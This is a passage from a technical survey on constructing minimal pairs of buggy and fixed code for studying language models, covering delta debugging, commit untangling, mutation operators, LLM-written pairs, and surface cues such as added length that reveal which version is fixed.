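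The last repair is short, but it crashes on an empty list, for which the buggy version correctly returned 0. The test doesn't cover that case. Only the first repair changes a single property, as a minimal pair requires. The number of properties changed is the one measure that no tool can compute, because someone has to decide what counts as a property.

Token and tree counts can also give different sizes for the same change. Changing `a - b + c` to `a - (b + c)` adds two tokens but rearranges the tree. Wrapping a long block in an `if` changes the indentation of every line but adds little more than the condition to the tree.

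*PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with human judgement. Three annotators saw pairs of test-passing patches for 50 Defects4J bugs and chose the more reasonable patch in each pair. Where the measures conflicted, the number of changed characters agreed well with the annotators' choices (0.68 to 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while counts of changed lines and tokens did no better than chance. The conflicting cases differed between measures, so these figures are not strictly comparable. The annotators were judging which patch a reviewer would prefer, and a reviewer may accept differences that would spoil an experiment.

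One Defects4J bug needs only a single-token change. A loop over command-line options stops at the first option that is switched off, and replacing `break` with `continue` fixes the bug. A fine-tuned model's patch also passed the tests but added an unnecessary check for null or empty strings.

Developers' patches are usually smaller than those from automated repair systems. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) counted the lines added and deleted in successful patches from 28 such systems. The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers had. On a complexity measure based on operators and operands, the median excess was only 6%, so the size of the gap again depends on the measure.

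### Shrinking a fix by rerunning the tests

Delta debugging is a method for reducing a set of changes while preserving some result, in this case that the tests pass. In its simplest form, it starts with the complete fix and tries to do without each edit in turn. Suppose `can_pay` now takes a fee as well, and a commit makes five edits to it:

| Edit | Buggy version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `# The balance must exceed the cost.` | `# The balance must cover the cost.` |
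| 2 | `cost = price - fee` | `cost = price + fee` |
| 3 | `if cost < 0: cost = 0` | `cost = max(cost, 0)` |
| 4 | `ok = balance > cost` | `ok = balance >= cost` |
| 5 | `return ok == True` | `return ok` |

There are two tests. `can_pay(5, 5, 0)` should return `True`, and `can_pay(5, 5, 1)` should return `False`. Both fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. The procedure then goes as follows:

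| Edit dropped | Edits still applied | Tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Pass | Leave it out |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | Second test fails | Put it back |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5 | Pass | Leave it out |
| 4 | 2, 5 | First test fails | Put it back |
| 5 | 2, 4 | Pass | Leave it out |

Edits 2 and 4 remain. They repair different faults, so the smallest set of edits that passes the tests still changes two properties. A researcher can make two pairs by starting with the repaired function and undoing a different edit for each pair.

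With a weak test suite, the procedure can drop edits that the fix needs. Without the second test, for example, it would also drop edit 2, and the "fixed" version would still subtract the fee.

The result can also depend on the order in which the procedure tries to drop changes. Suppose a developer guards against zero both in `slice_size`, the function that divides by `num_splits`, and in its caller. Either check alone prevents the crash. If the procedure first drops the check in the caller, the one in `slice_size` remains, and the function differs between the two versions. If it starts with the check in `slice_size`, only the caller's check remains, and the two versions of `slice_size` are identical.

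The procedure can also keep unnecessary edits when they depend on each other. If one edit defines a helper function and a later one calls it, dropping the definition first makes the program crash, so the definition stays. The procedure may then drop the call, leaving a helper that nothing uses. A second pass would remove it. But when a commit renames a variable in two places, repeated passes fail because undoing either change alone breaks the code.

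Full versions of delta debugging reduce this problem by trying to drop large groups of edits before single ones, which also saves test runs. They still do not guarantee the smallest set. A researcher can test all 32 combinations of five edits, but 30 edits have over a billion combinations. Luo and colleagues think the repeated test runs take too much computation for large-scale program repair. For a few hundred pairs with fast tests, the runs seem acceptable.

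### Separating edits by purpose

Most mined commits have no suitable test, so researchers have also tried to separate edits by purpose, which is called commit untangling. Older tools link edits that share data or control flow, which can split a single task into pieces. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a commit that creates a search index, queries it and deletes it in three separate loops. No variable connects the edits, but together they extend one test. The researchers checked 734 commits from two C# projects by hand and found related edits with no data or control flow between them in 71% of the commits from one project and 62% from the other. About a third of the commits were tangled.

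Their tool uses three language-model agents. One looks for links in data and control flow, another looks for similar wording or a shared purpose, and a third reconciles the two proposals over several rounds. The tool improved on the best earlier method by 44% on 1,612 tangled C# commits and by 82% on about 14,000 Java ones. These gains are relative, so a dataset builder can't tell from them what share of the edits ends up in the right group.

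Such scores usually come from artificial data. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure that merges several developers' commits into one patch and measures how well a tool recovers the originals. One dataset that Luo and colleagues use contains 1,400 tangled commits, all mixed from the same 350 atomic (single-purpose) commits. Merging commits provides a known answer, but it probably makes the task easier. Commits written separately will seldom change the same line, whereas a developer who tidies an expression while repairing it leaves both changes in one line, with no boundary between them. The original commits may also be only one of several reasonable ways to group the changes.

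Jiang and colleagues also require that the program still run after each part is applied. In their example, a patch replaces the entry `local` with `sqlite` in a table of storage systems and changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`. Applying either edit alone leaves the default naming an entry that doesn't exist, and the program fails to load, so the two edits have to stay together.

RucTangle has a language model sort the edits into an ordered series of commits, then applies them one by one and checks the program after each. If a check fails, it first tries another order, then has the model revise the grouping, at most twice. As a last resort, it merges neighbouring commits. On 131 patches written by an AI coding agent, every series it produced ran at each step, compared with 63 to 79% for four other methods. The merging step nearly guarantees this result, since a single large commit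 would also count as a success, but the tool fell back on one commit in only 0.8% of cases, and the median series had eight commits.

"Runs" here means only that the testing program can find and load the tests, whether or not they pass. Among tests that pass at the end, an average of 1.7% broke along the way, compared with 16 to 32% for the other methods. The study did not directly measure whether each commit had a single purpose. Its patches were much larger than a typical repair, with a median of 350 added lines. For a minimal pair, the test for the fault must load on both versions, and it must also fail on one and pass on the other.

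### When shrinking damages the pair

Untangling can remove part of the repair. Luo and colleagues applied Atomizer, an existing untangling tool, to patches written by the repair system SWE-agent and kept only what the tool identified as the fix. SWE-agent had resolved 333 issues, and untangling broke 217 of those repairs. Atomizer sorts edits by purpose without checking that the selected part works by itself.

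The researchers' own model rewrites the patch instead of selecting edits from it. Across four repair systems, it reduced the average patch from 242% larger than the developer's to 4% larger, and the rewritten patches resolved at least as many issues in almost every setting. However, a rewritten patch may contain code that was in neither version, so rewriting a mined pair this way would turn it into a generated one.

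Discarding refactorings automatically is risky too. Herbold and colleagues ran a refactoring detector, which marked 23,682 lines. The human labellers agreed that 21.6% of those lines were part of the bug fix. The study used the tool's first version, and the researchers note that a later release may do better.

Sometimes a repair passes its tests but leaves code no developer would write. In the `can_pay` example, delta debugging drops edit 1 because no test depends on a comment. The shrunken version keeps the old comment that the balance must exceed the cost, directly above code that accepts an equal balance. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that comments that contradict the code can mislead language models, so this pair would be worse than the original. Stripping comments from both versions avoids the problem. Leftover helper functions and unused variables are harder to detect, and they make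 the fixed version look unlike ordinary code.

A different remedy is needed when the fix depends on a refactoring. Suppose a developer moves the cost calculation into a new function, `full_cost`, and then corrects `can_pay` by calling it. Without the refactoring, the corrected `can_pay` would call a function that does not exist. The researcher can apply the refactoring to both versions, so that they differ only in the call. The researcher should then rerun the test on both, because the refactoring may have removed the bug. The resulting pair is cleaner, but its buggy version was never committed.

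## Pairs made by mutation and by language models

Researchers make most generated pairs by putting a fault into working code or having a language model write both versions, rather than by copying a refactoring into a buggy version that was actually committed. This gives far more control over what differs, but the faults may be unlike the mistakes programmers make.

### Mutation by rule

A mutation operator is a rule for one small edit to correct code. Three such edits to the fixed version of `can_pay` give these mutants:

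| Version | Code | `can_pay(5, 5)` | `can_pay(9, 5)` | `can_pay(3, 5)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | `return balance >= price` | True | True | False |
| Comparison replaced | `return balance > price` | False | True | False |
| Comparison replaced | `return balance == price` | True | False | False |
| Result replaced | `return True` | True | True | True |

The first mutant recreates the bug that the developer fixed. A test that checks for the fixed version's result kills any mutant that returns a different one.

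Ribeiro and colleagues built pairs in this way from two collections of Python exercises. HumanEval has 164 short, self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that use libraries such as numpy. Each task comes with a correct solution and tests. The researchers used 20 operators, which either alter arithmetic, comparisons, constants, variables, conditions and return values or delete a statement. The operators work on the syntax tree, so a mutant always parses and differs from the solution in one known place.

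Before applying a mutation operator, their program infers the type of each value. In Python, `+` joins two strings but `-` doesn't work on strings, so replacing `+` with `-` would crash the function with a type error. The tests wouldn't filter out such a mutant, because a crash counts as a failure. Without the type check, the dataset would include many programs that a model could classify as broken regardless of what the exercise asks for.

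The researchers then ran the tests on every mutant and kept only those that failed at least one, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval. This ensures that the buggy version behaves differently from the original, because some mutations have no effect. For example, changing `if cost < 0: cost = 0` to `if cost <= 0: cost = 0` only adds the case where a cost of zero is set to zero.

A mutant can also survive because the tests are weak. If the tests for `can_pay` covered only the last two columns of the table, they would kill the mutant with `return True` but miss the one with `>`. Keeping only killed mutants therefore favours obvious faults over subtle ones when the tests miss boundary cases.

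BigCodeBench has roughly 25 killed mutants per task and HumanEval roughly 32. Mutants of the same solution are not independent evidence, so by default the researchers drew one per task when fitting their correctness directions. Statement deletion produced about 31% of the BigCodeBench mutants and always makes the buggy version shorter, so for activation patching it would be safer to keep only operators that swap one token for another.

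Finally, Ribeiro and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrite each killed mutant so that the same fault would appear in code that looks different. The rewrites were meant to preserve the mutant's behaviour, for example by only renaming variables. They reran the tests and kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant. This left 9,585 rewrites for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval, about a third of the mutants.

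Rerunning the tests matters because language models often change a program's behaviour when told to preserve it. *StaAgent* (2025) asked models for equivalent variants of programs with known bugs. Only 69% of the variants passed validation, and some of the others had lost the bug.

The rewrites vary variable names and layout, so no single name or layout marks the faulty code. But the researchers rewrote only the mutants, so in those pairs Qwen's style appears only in the faulty version. Rewriting the correct solutions in the same way would remove this cue. The cue may have mattered little here, since adding the rewrites hardly changed how well a correctness direction separated solutions from mutants.

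### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their type check cannot tell whether anyone would make a given mistake. One way to compare a mutant with a real bug is to see whether they fail the same tests. Let $T_m$ be the set of tests that fail on the mutant and $T_b$ the set that fail on the real bug. The Ochiai coefficient is

$$\frac{|T_m\cap T_b|}{\sqrt{|T_m|\,|T_b|}}.$$

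The coefficient is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 if they have no test in common. If a mutant fails four tests and the real bug fails one of those four, it is $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) averages the coefficient over all the distinct mutants made for a bug. The coefficient measures only behaviour. Two faults that break the same tests can look completely different in the code, so a high value is weak evidence that a language model would process them alike.

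Few generated faults pass a strict version of this check. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) used Java vulnerabilities from an earlier project, in which CodeBERT had produced thousands of candidates. Only about 4% of these candidates failed the same tests as a real vulnerability, with the same error messages.

Researchers can also generate each kind of mistake about as often as people make it. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) classifies students' errors in Prolog and weights the mutation operators accordingly. In the resulting 16,000 buggy programs, most error types were within 2 percentage points of their share among students' errors. The largest gap was for the cut, an instruction that stops Prolog from searching for further answers. Missing or unnecessary cuts made up 6.9% of the students' errors but 1.3%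 of the generated ones. Matching these shares makes the overall mix more realistic, but an individual mutant may still have its error in a place where no student would make one.

Evidence is mixed on whether generated faults are easier for language models than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed 42 hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 bugs in code that a language model had written, but only 9 of 504 single-operator mutants of the same designs. The study calls the first group real bugs, although no person made them. Both miss rates are low partly because the models rejected designs readily, including the correct design in 21 to 22% of cases.

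The same study shows why labels need checking. At first, most models seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one generator. The researchers then audited the simulations used to label designs as faulty and found that this apparent weakness was largely an artefact of the labelling.

Garg and Degiovanni found the opposite pattern when they asked 14 models to repair vulnerabilities. Between them, the models repaired 8 of the 15 real vulnerabilities and 10 of the 41 artificial ones. However, 23 of the artificial vulnerabilities are versions of just three real ones, and no model repaired those three or any of their artificial versions. Without them, the models repaired 8 of 12 real vulnerabilities and 10 of 18 artificial ones, a difference too small to mean much. The models may also have seen the published repairs of the real vulnerabilities during training.

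People may not notice a difference either. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had judges try to tell natural bugs from bugs inserted by a language model, and found no evidence that experts could do so reliably. A language model might still pick up regularities that a human reader misses.

Rule-based tools produce mutants quickly, but many are unusable. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), the rule-based tool mutmut took 2.4 seconds per mutant, but only about one in twenty passed the study's checks, so each passing mutant took 42 to 54 seconds. A language model took 7 to 12 times as long as mutmut to write each mutant, but less time per passing mutant.

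### Writing new pairs from real examples

Eslamloo and Roy had only 170 real Java pairs, so they used language models to write thousands more. Their first attempt used no real code. They told GPT-4o which exception the buggy method should throw, how the failure should occur and what the program was for. In a sample of 1,050 of these pairs, 85.6% were valid.

For `IllegalArgumentException`, which Java methods usually throw to reject a bad argument, the share was only 36.0%. The typical invalid pair was the wrong way round, like the real fixes that Eslamloo and Roy excluded because they add a missing exception. This is an invented example:

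```java
// Labelled buggy
void setAge(int age) { this.age = age; }

// Labelled fixed
void setAge(int age) {
    if (age < 0) throw new IllegalArgumentException();
    this.age = age;
}
```

Missing checks are a very common kind of bug, so the model presumably defaulted to the usual repair. Eslamloo and Roy then changed the prompt to forbid this explicitly and switched off one of their filters. Validity rose to 58.7%, but 59 of the 62 remaining invalid pairs were still reversed.

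For the main dataset, they put one or two real pairs into each prompt, with a diff of each repair. They asked for the same kind of mistake and the same form of repair, but with different names, subject matter and logic. Most prompts also gave a target length based on the examples, give or take 40%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the pairs because, in a trial of six models, the methods it wrote had been closest to real ones. With real examples, the share of valid pairs for `IllegalArgumentException` rose to 81.1%.

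One of the resulting pairs differs in a single expression:

```diff
-    if (priority.equalsIgnoreCase("HIGH")) {
+    if ("HIGH".equalsIgnoreCase(priority)) {
```

The buggy version calls a method on `priority`, so it crashes when `priority` is null. The fixed version calls the method on the constant text, which is never null. The repair only rearranges the expression, so the two versions have almost the same length.

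Not every pair is so compact, partly because Eslamloo and Roy rejected pairs whose two versions were nearly identical, to exclude trivial or empty repairs. This was one of the two most common reasons for rejection. The filter makes sense for training data, but it may have removed some of the best candidates for activation patching.

Checking the remaining pairs was harder than expected. In a trial with 170 pairs, one annotator accepted 57% and the other 28%. They largely agreed on whether the buggy method could throw the exception, but often disagreed on whether the repair had dealt with it. Both had asked whether the repaired method could throw that exception anywhere. In the notation used for `slice_size`, they wanted $B(f_{\text{fixed}})$ to contain no situation that leads to the exception. But a minimal pair needs only one situation that belongs to $B(f_{\text{buggy}})$ and not to $B(f_{\text{fixed}})$.

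Eslamloo and Roy therefore had a language model check each pair in two steps. The model first looked for an expression at the changed location that could throw the exception, and for a specific input or object state that would trigger it. It then judged whether the same trigger still caused the exception at that location in the fixed version. Three models applied this rule to the trial pairs, accepting 83 to 87% of them and agreeing with each other in at least 94% of cases. The researchers adopted the rule only after seeing the annotators disagree, and its narrower question was bound to accept more pairs, but that question is still the right one for a minimal pair.

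Of 4,900 candidates, 4,112 passed. In another 168, the fault was present but the repair did not remove it. Claude rewrote each of these repairs once, and 163 of them then passed, which brought the dataset to 4,275 pairs.

A language model can misjudge what code would do, so Eslamloo and Roy also tested a sample of 500 pairs by running them. GPT-5.5 was given both methods and the diff, but not the first model's reasoning, and wrote a program to trigger the exception. In 421 cases (84.2%), the buggy method threw it at the changed location and the fixed method did not. The actual share of valid pairs is probably higher, because in 44 of the other cases, triggering the failure would have required a stand-in object to return a bad value, which the researchers did not allow. Confirmation rates ranged from 100% for string-index errors to 53% for `IllegalStateException`, which a method throws when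 it is called at the wrong time. A causal study could keep only confirmed pairs, but this would favour faults that are easy to trigger in isolation.

When an example has fewer than 15 statements, the median generated method is as long as the example. When it has more than 25, the median generated method has only about 81% as many statements, so an example of 50 statements typically leads to a method of about 40, even though most prompts stated a target length. Without examples or a target length, GPT-4o wrote null-pointer methods with a median of 3 statements, compared with 9 in real code. With both, the median rose to 9, but the experiment does not show which of the two made the difference.

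The generated methods also contain less code unrelated to the fault. Real methods with a null-pointer bug contain 0.46 casts on average (a cast treats a value as another type), while the generated ones contain 0.07. In the string-index pairs, array accesses drop from 0.86 per method to 0.02. Eslamloo and Roy found no such shortage of the constructs that produce the fault. A fault is probably easier to find with less unrelated code around it, so experiments on these pairs may overstate how well a model detects these faults in production code.

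### Training a model to reverse historical fixes

A general-purpose model that is repeatedly asked for bugs tends to repeat familiar ones. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 9-billion-parameter model on historical fixes in reverse. The model reads the repaired file and learns to output the diff that brings the bug back. For `can_pay`, it would read the version with `>=` and learn to produce the edit that restores `>`. The training set contained 13,407 transformations from 688 repositories, selected from more than 134,000 recorded fixes to Python projects.

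The trained model can then insert bugs into any Python file. In a second variant, the model describes the change in words, and another model carries it out as an ordinary instruction without being told that the result will be faulty. Either way, a bug counts only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.

To measure realism, three engineers compared each generated bug with a real one from the same context and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter. They chose the generated bug in 55.9% of cases for the first variant and 61.2% for the second, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. The test therefore measures how typical a bug seems, since a generated bug cannot be more real than a real one.

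The bugs are also varied. When the researchers sampled 200 edits for each of 50 files, 88% of the usable edits were distinct, compared with 62% for a general model that they only prompted.

However, the edits are far from minimal. They change 18.8 lines on average, compared with 14.3 in a standard benchmark of real issues. Chen and colleagues count this as a strength because they want difficult tasks for coding agents. The training data may partly explain the size of the edits. A reversed fix also reverses the incidental edits in the same commit, so the model may have learned to add such edits too. The researchers removed fixes that consisted mostly of changes to comments, imports or formatting, but a refactoring mixed with a repair could pass that filter.

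Delta debugging could shrink these edits, since each bug comes with a failing test. The resulting pairs would be closer to minimal, but the bugs might be less realistic than the ones the engineers judged.

*BugPilot* (2025) instead lets bugs arise by accident. A coding agent adds a feature to a project, and if that breaks an existing test, the result counts as a bug. The study found that bugs inserted on purpose were less diverse and usually much simpler than real ones. But the buggy version also contains a whole new feature, so it makes a poor minimal pair with the original. The method also uses many tokens. Chen and colleagues measured about 2.3 million per bug, compared with 17,000 for their own first variant.

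### Asking a model to reverse the label

For *VISION*, GPT-4o-mini made the minimally altered copies with opposite labels. The researchers started with C functions from PrimeVul that concern improper input validation, where a program fails to check data from outside, and obtained 27,556 functions in 13,778 pairs:

| | Labelled safe | Labelled vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Original functions | 13,349 | 429 |
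| Functions edited by GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 13,349 |

The dataset has equal numbers of safe and vulnerable functions, but GPT-4o-mini edited 97% of the vulnerable functions and only 3% of the safe ones. A detector could therefore classify 97% of the functions correctly just by recognising those edits.

This makes the headline results hard to interpret. The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs in which a detector flags the vulnerable version and clears the safe one. It was 4.5% for a detector trained only on original functions and 95.8% for one trained on equal shares of original and edited functions. The researchers repeated the rarer kinds of example in the training data, which weakens the link between editing and label there. But the link remains in the test set, which consists of complete pairs drawn from the same data.

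Another of their results suggests that the detector learned more than who had edited the code. When they trained it only on edited functions, where editing cannot reveal the label, it still classified 79.9% of the test functions correctly. Its pair-correct rate was only 41.5%, because it flagged both versions in 57% of pairs.

The labels are also uncertain, because they record what GPT-4o-mini was told to do, and nobody ran the code. In one example from the study, a safe function passes a fixed value to a network command. The edited version passes a new parameter, `user_input`, instead. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the command does with its argument and, as with `slice_size`, on the callers. The name `user_input` is also a strong clue to the label. The study acknowledges that some edits may be unrealistic or noisy, and proposes formal verification as a next step.

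### Choosing a source of pairs

Researchers could also have coding agents find and repair bugs in existing code. These bugs would be found rather than generated, but the dataset would still depend on who looked for them. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood at the start of 2025. They identified 2,457 bugs already present in the code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, then had agents based on ten models search the same code.

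The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed. Most of the agents' other findings were real bugs too, and evaluators judged about 85% of all findings valid. But the agents and the maintainers dealt with different kinds of bug:

| Kind of bug | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Unhandled special value, such as zero | 13.9% | 9.1% |
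| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |

Even within one kind of bug, repeated runs of one model overlapped far more with each other than with the maintainers' fixes. A dataset of bugs found by agents would therefore contain too many local mistakes and too few omissions to represent what maintainers repair. The maintainers' fixes are also a biased sample, because they depend on what users notice and report.

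*PROBE* did not study bugs written by models, so it cannot show whether they have the same bias. Many standard mutation operators change arithmetic or comparisons, but such changes make up only a tenth of the maintainers' fixes in *PROBE*. Omissions are harder to imitate by rule. Deleting a branch from finished code comes close, but a programmer who never thought of a case may also have written the rest of the function differently.

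The main sources of pairs compare as follows:

| | Mined pairs | Rule-made mutants | Model-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Low, because fixes contain incidental edits | High: one edit in a known place, often a single token | Varies from one expression to the 19-line average of Chen and colleagues |
| Realism | Programmers made the mistakes, but the filters favour small, local ones | Some mistakes may be ones nobody makes | Often convincing to people, but longer methods lose surrounding code |
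| Label certainty | Often weak, unless a test fails before the fix and passes after it | High, as far as the tests are correct | 84% confirmed by running Eslamloo and Roy's sample; not tested in *VISION* |
| Scale | Hundreds with strict checks, many thousands without | Over 32,000 from about 1,300 exercises | Thousands, limited by the cost of checking |
| Leakage | Models may have seen both versions in training | Models may have seen the correct version, but probably not the mutant | The text is new, but may share an origin with real test cases |

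If a model has memorised the correct solution to a public exercise, it may respond to a mutant only because one token differs from the memorised version. Researchers could mistake this response for knowledge of the fault. Mutating code published after the model's training would reduce this leakage risk.

Researchers can also compare the fixed version of a function from a mined pair with both the bug that the developer repaired and several mutants. *RTLReviewBench* used this design for hardware. Because the correct code is the same in every comparison, differences between functions cannot explain why a model responds to the mutants but not to the original bug. Researchers can choose mutants whose tokens line up with those of the fixed version, which makes them suitable for locating an effect by activation patching. They can then use the mined bug to test whether the same layers and positions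 matter for a real mistake.

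## Surface differences that reveal the label

Both versions of `can_pay` have one comparison operator in the same place, so neither looks more complete. In most mined pairs, the fixed version does look more complete, because a repair usually adds something, such as a check, a branch or a call. Someone who knows nothing about the fault can therefore often guess which version is fixed.

Matching the versions controls for shared factors such as the project, the programmer and the task, but it does not remove this clue, because the added code exists only in the fixed version and is often the repair itself. A larger sample doesn't help either, because only random differences cancel out over many pairs. If four repairs in five add code, the average difference between buggy and fixed activations includes the effect of added code as well as the effect of the fault.

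### What repairs add

According to *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?* (2022), 41.9% of 393 bug fixes added conditions or branches, and 10.1% added code to catch exceptions. A further 11.6% replaced a type or method with a similar one. Such a replacement can reveal the label when the new method is known to be safer. In C, for example, `snprintf` takes a size limit that `sprintf` lacks. A model trained on many such replacements can favour `snprintf` without determining whether the buffer could overflow.

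Repairs that only delete code are rare. *Dissection of a Bug Dataset* (2018) found that, of the 395 patches in Defects4J, 118 only add code and nine only remove it.

Security patches often leave the dangerous operation unchanged. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, marked the statements that an attacker could exploit in 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul. In 113 of the 200 pairs, the patch changes none of those statements, and 58 patches only insert code, typically a check before the dangerous statement. The missing check may well be the fault in such a pair, so it is correct for a model to use the check as evidence. But a model could respond the same way to any check, including a useless one. *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (2025) found that simpler repair tools often added guards or `throw` statements that suppressed an error without fixing its cause.

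Comments can reveal the label too. Fewer than a fifth of the Java methods that Vitale and colleagues mined had any, and one of those had a comment saying that the method was wrong. To imitate well-documented code, they had GPT-3.5 write new comments based on the fixed versions. Repair models trained and tested with these comments were up to three times as accurate. Part of that gain may have come from comments that described a step missing from the buggy code. In a minimal pair with the same comment on both sides, only the fixed version would match it. That is useful if the comment is meant to state the programmer's intention, but any effect then depends on a mismatch between comment and code.

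Even invisible characters can help reveal the label. Bian and colleagues found spaces at the ends of lines in 59% of the Big-Vul functions that fixing commits had changed, compared with 2.3% of the other functions. A detector can use these spaces to help identify functions from fixing commits, which include all the functions labelled vulnerable. The spaces do not necessarily distinguish the two versions of a pair.

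### The length rule on real Java pairs

Eslamloo and Roy measured how far the simplest of these clues goes. They used their 170 real pairs, each a Java method before and after the repair of a runtime exception, and set models the task of picking out the buggy version when both were shown in random order. They call the tendency of repairs to lengthen code repair growth. Counting tokens gives the following split:

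| Fixed version | Pairs | Share | Correct answers from the length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 134 | 78.8% | 134 |
| Equal in length | 20 | 11.8% | 10 |
| Shorter | 16 | 9.4% | 0 |

The length rule says that the longer version is the fixed one. It has to guess when the lengths are equal, so each tie counts as half a correct answer. Its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{134+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 20}{170}=\frac{144}{170}=84.7\%.$$

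Most of the models Eslamloo and Roy tried did worse than this. They trained CodeBERT and CodeT5, a similar small model, on their generated pairs, leaving out any pair derived from a bug used in the test. They also trained two conventional classifiers on differences in 35 surface features, such as the number of tokens, casts and null comparisons. The three large models had no training on the task.

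| Method | All 170 pairs | 36 pairs without growth |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Surface features, logistic regression | 82.1% | 45.8% |
| Surface features, random forest | 83.2% | 34.7% |
| CodeBERT | 70.4% | 54.2% |
| CodeT5 | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 97.2% |

The right-hand column covers the 20 pairs of equal length and the 16 in which the fixed version is shorter. On these pairs, neither CodeBERT nor CodeT5 did measurably better than guessing. The two columns imply that CodeBERT was right on about 75% of the pairs in which the fixed version is longer, and CodeT5 on about 81%.

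The two models may not simply compare lengths. A model that did so would be wrong on all 16 pairs with a shorter fixed version and would score 27.8%, like the rule, but both models scored well above that. They may instead respond to something that usually accompanies added length, such as an extra check, and guess when they don't find it. They may also use both length and some weak knowledge of faults, and the two could have cancelled each other out.

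CodeBERT's lower accuracy on long pairs also fits the idea that the models depend on seeing what the repair added. Both models accept at most 512 tokens for the two methods together. Of the 170 pairs, 122 are longer than that, and cutting off the end hides how much longer one version is. CodeBERT was right on 86.7% of the 48 pairs that fit, close to the length rule's 87.5% on the same pairs, but on only 63.9% of the pairs that were cut. Long methods may also be harder for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut.

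GPT-5.5 was right on 34 of the 36 pairs without growth, and Gemini was right on 35. Both models can therefore tell the versions apart without the extra length. But the sample is small, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's accuracy is wide, from about 82% to 98%.

The result also doesn't show how the two models chose. They may have detected the faults or a habit of careful programmers, such as calling `equalsIgnoreCase` on the constant instead of the variable, or they may have memorised the published repairs. The task is also easier than finding a fault in a single method, because comparing the versions shows which line matters.

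Another reason for caution about Llama's score is that the model tended to choose the first option. Llama was right in 97.8% of pairs when the buggy version came first and in 62.8% when that version came second. Eslamloo and Roy showed the large models each pair only once. Showing every pair in both orders would keep this preference from affecting the average.

Studies of activations do not always report such a baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between buggy and fixed versions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. The best result was an F1 score of 0.89 on a set of 90 bugs, where F1 combines the share of bugs found with the share of alarms that were right.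 The paper compared this with word frequencies and fine-tuned models, but not with length.

Melo and colleagues' classifiers received one method at a time and could not compare lengths within a pair, so growth in length alone is unlikely to explain the score. Added checks could explain more of it, because choosing the features that differ most favours the things that repairs change most often. Melo and colleagues warn that the features may reflect superficial token statistics.

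### When longer means more vulnerable

The same growth can push a detector towards the wrong answer. Bian and colleagues studied detectors that are trained on single functions and rate how likely each one is to be vulnerable. In PrimeVul, long functions are vulnerable far more often than short ones, so these detectors learn to rate longer code as riskier. A patch that adds a check then raises the rating.

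Of the 564 PrimeVul test pairs, the fixed version is longer in 475, the same length in 25 and shorter in 64. A rule that rates longer code as riskier would rate the vulnerable version as riskier in $(64+12.5)/564=13.6\%$ of pairs, counting ties as half. CodeBERT did so in 41.9% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, and in only 25.8% of those where the fix lengthened the code by more than 15%.

On Big-Vul, CodeBERT appeared much better. It rated the vulnerable version higher in 60.2% of pairs, and in 82% of those where the function grew the most. But for 98% of the vulnerable functions in the training data, Bian and colleagues had also included the fixed version as a harmless example, so CodeBERT had seen thousands of vulnerable functions alongside longer, safe copies. On the same test pairs, the 82% fell to 51% when they retrained CodeBERT without the fixed versions, and to 44% when they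 also made the likelihood of being vulnerable rise with length as steeply as in PrimeVul.

Whether growth raised or lowered the ratings therefore depended on the make-up of the training data. CodeBERT may also have learned something real about repaired code from the fixed versions, and removing them would have removed that too. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### A probe that follows added code

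A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activations. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones, using 1,000 C and C++ pairs. They averaged the activations at each layer over a function's tokens and tested each probe on projects absent from its training data. A pair counted as correct if the probe scored the vulnerable version higher.

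Across 67 models, the probe at the best layer ranked 76 to 83% of the pairs correctly. A classifier based on word frequencies managed 73%. The patched version is longer in 87.5% of these pairs, so the length rule beats every probe. (The main text credits the rule with 91%, while an appendix gives 87.5%.)

Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked separately at the 564 pairs whose two versions differ in length by less than 5%. The median probe ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for word frequencies. The abstract gives 0.5 for length, which is chance, so length should not help on these pairs.

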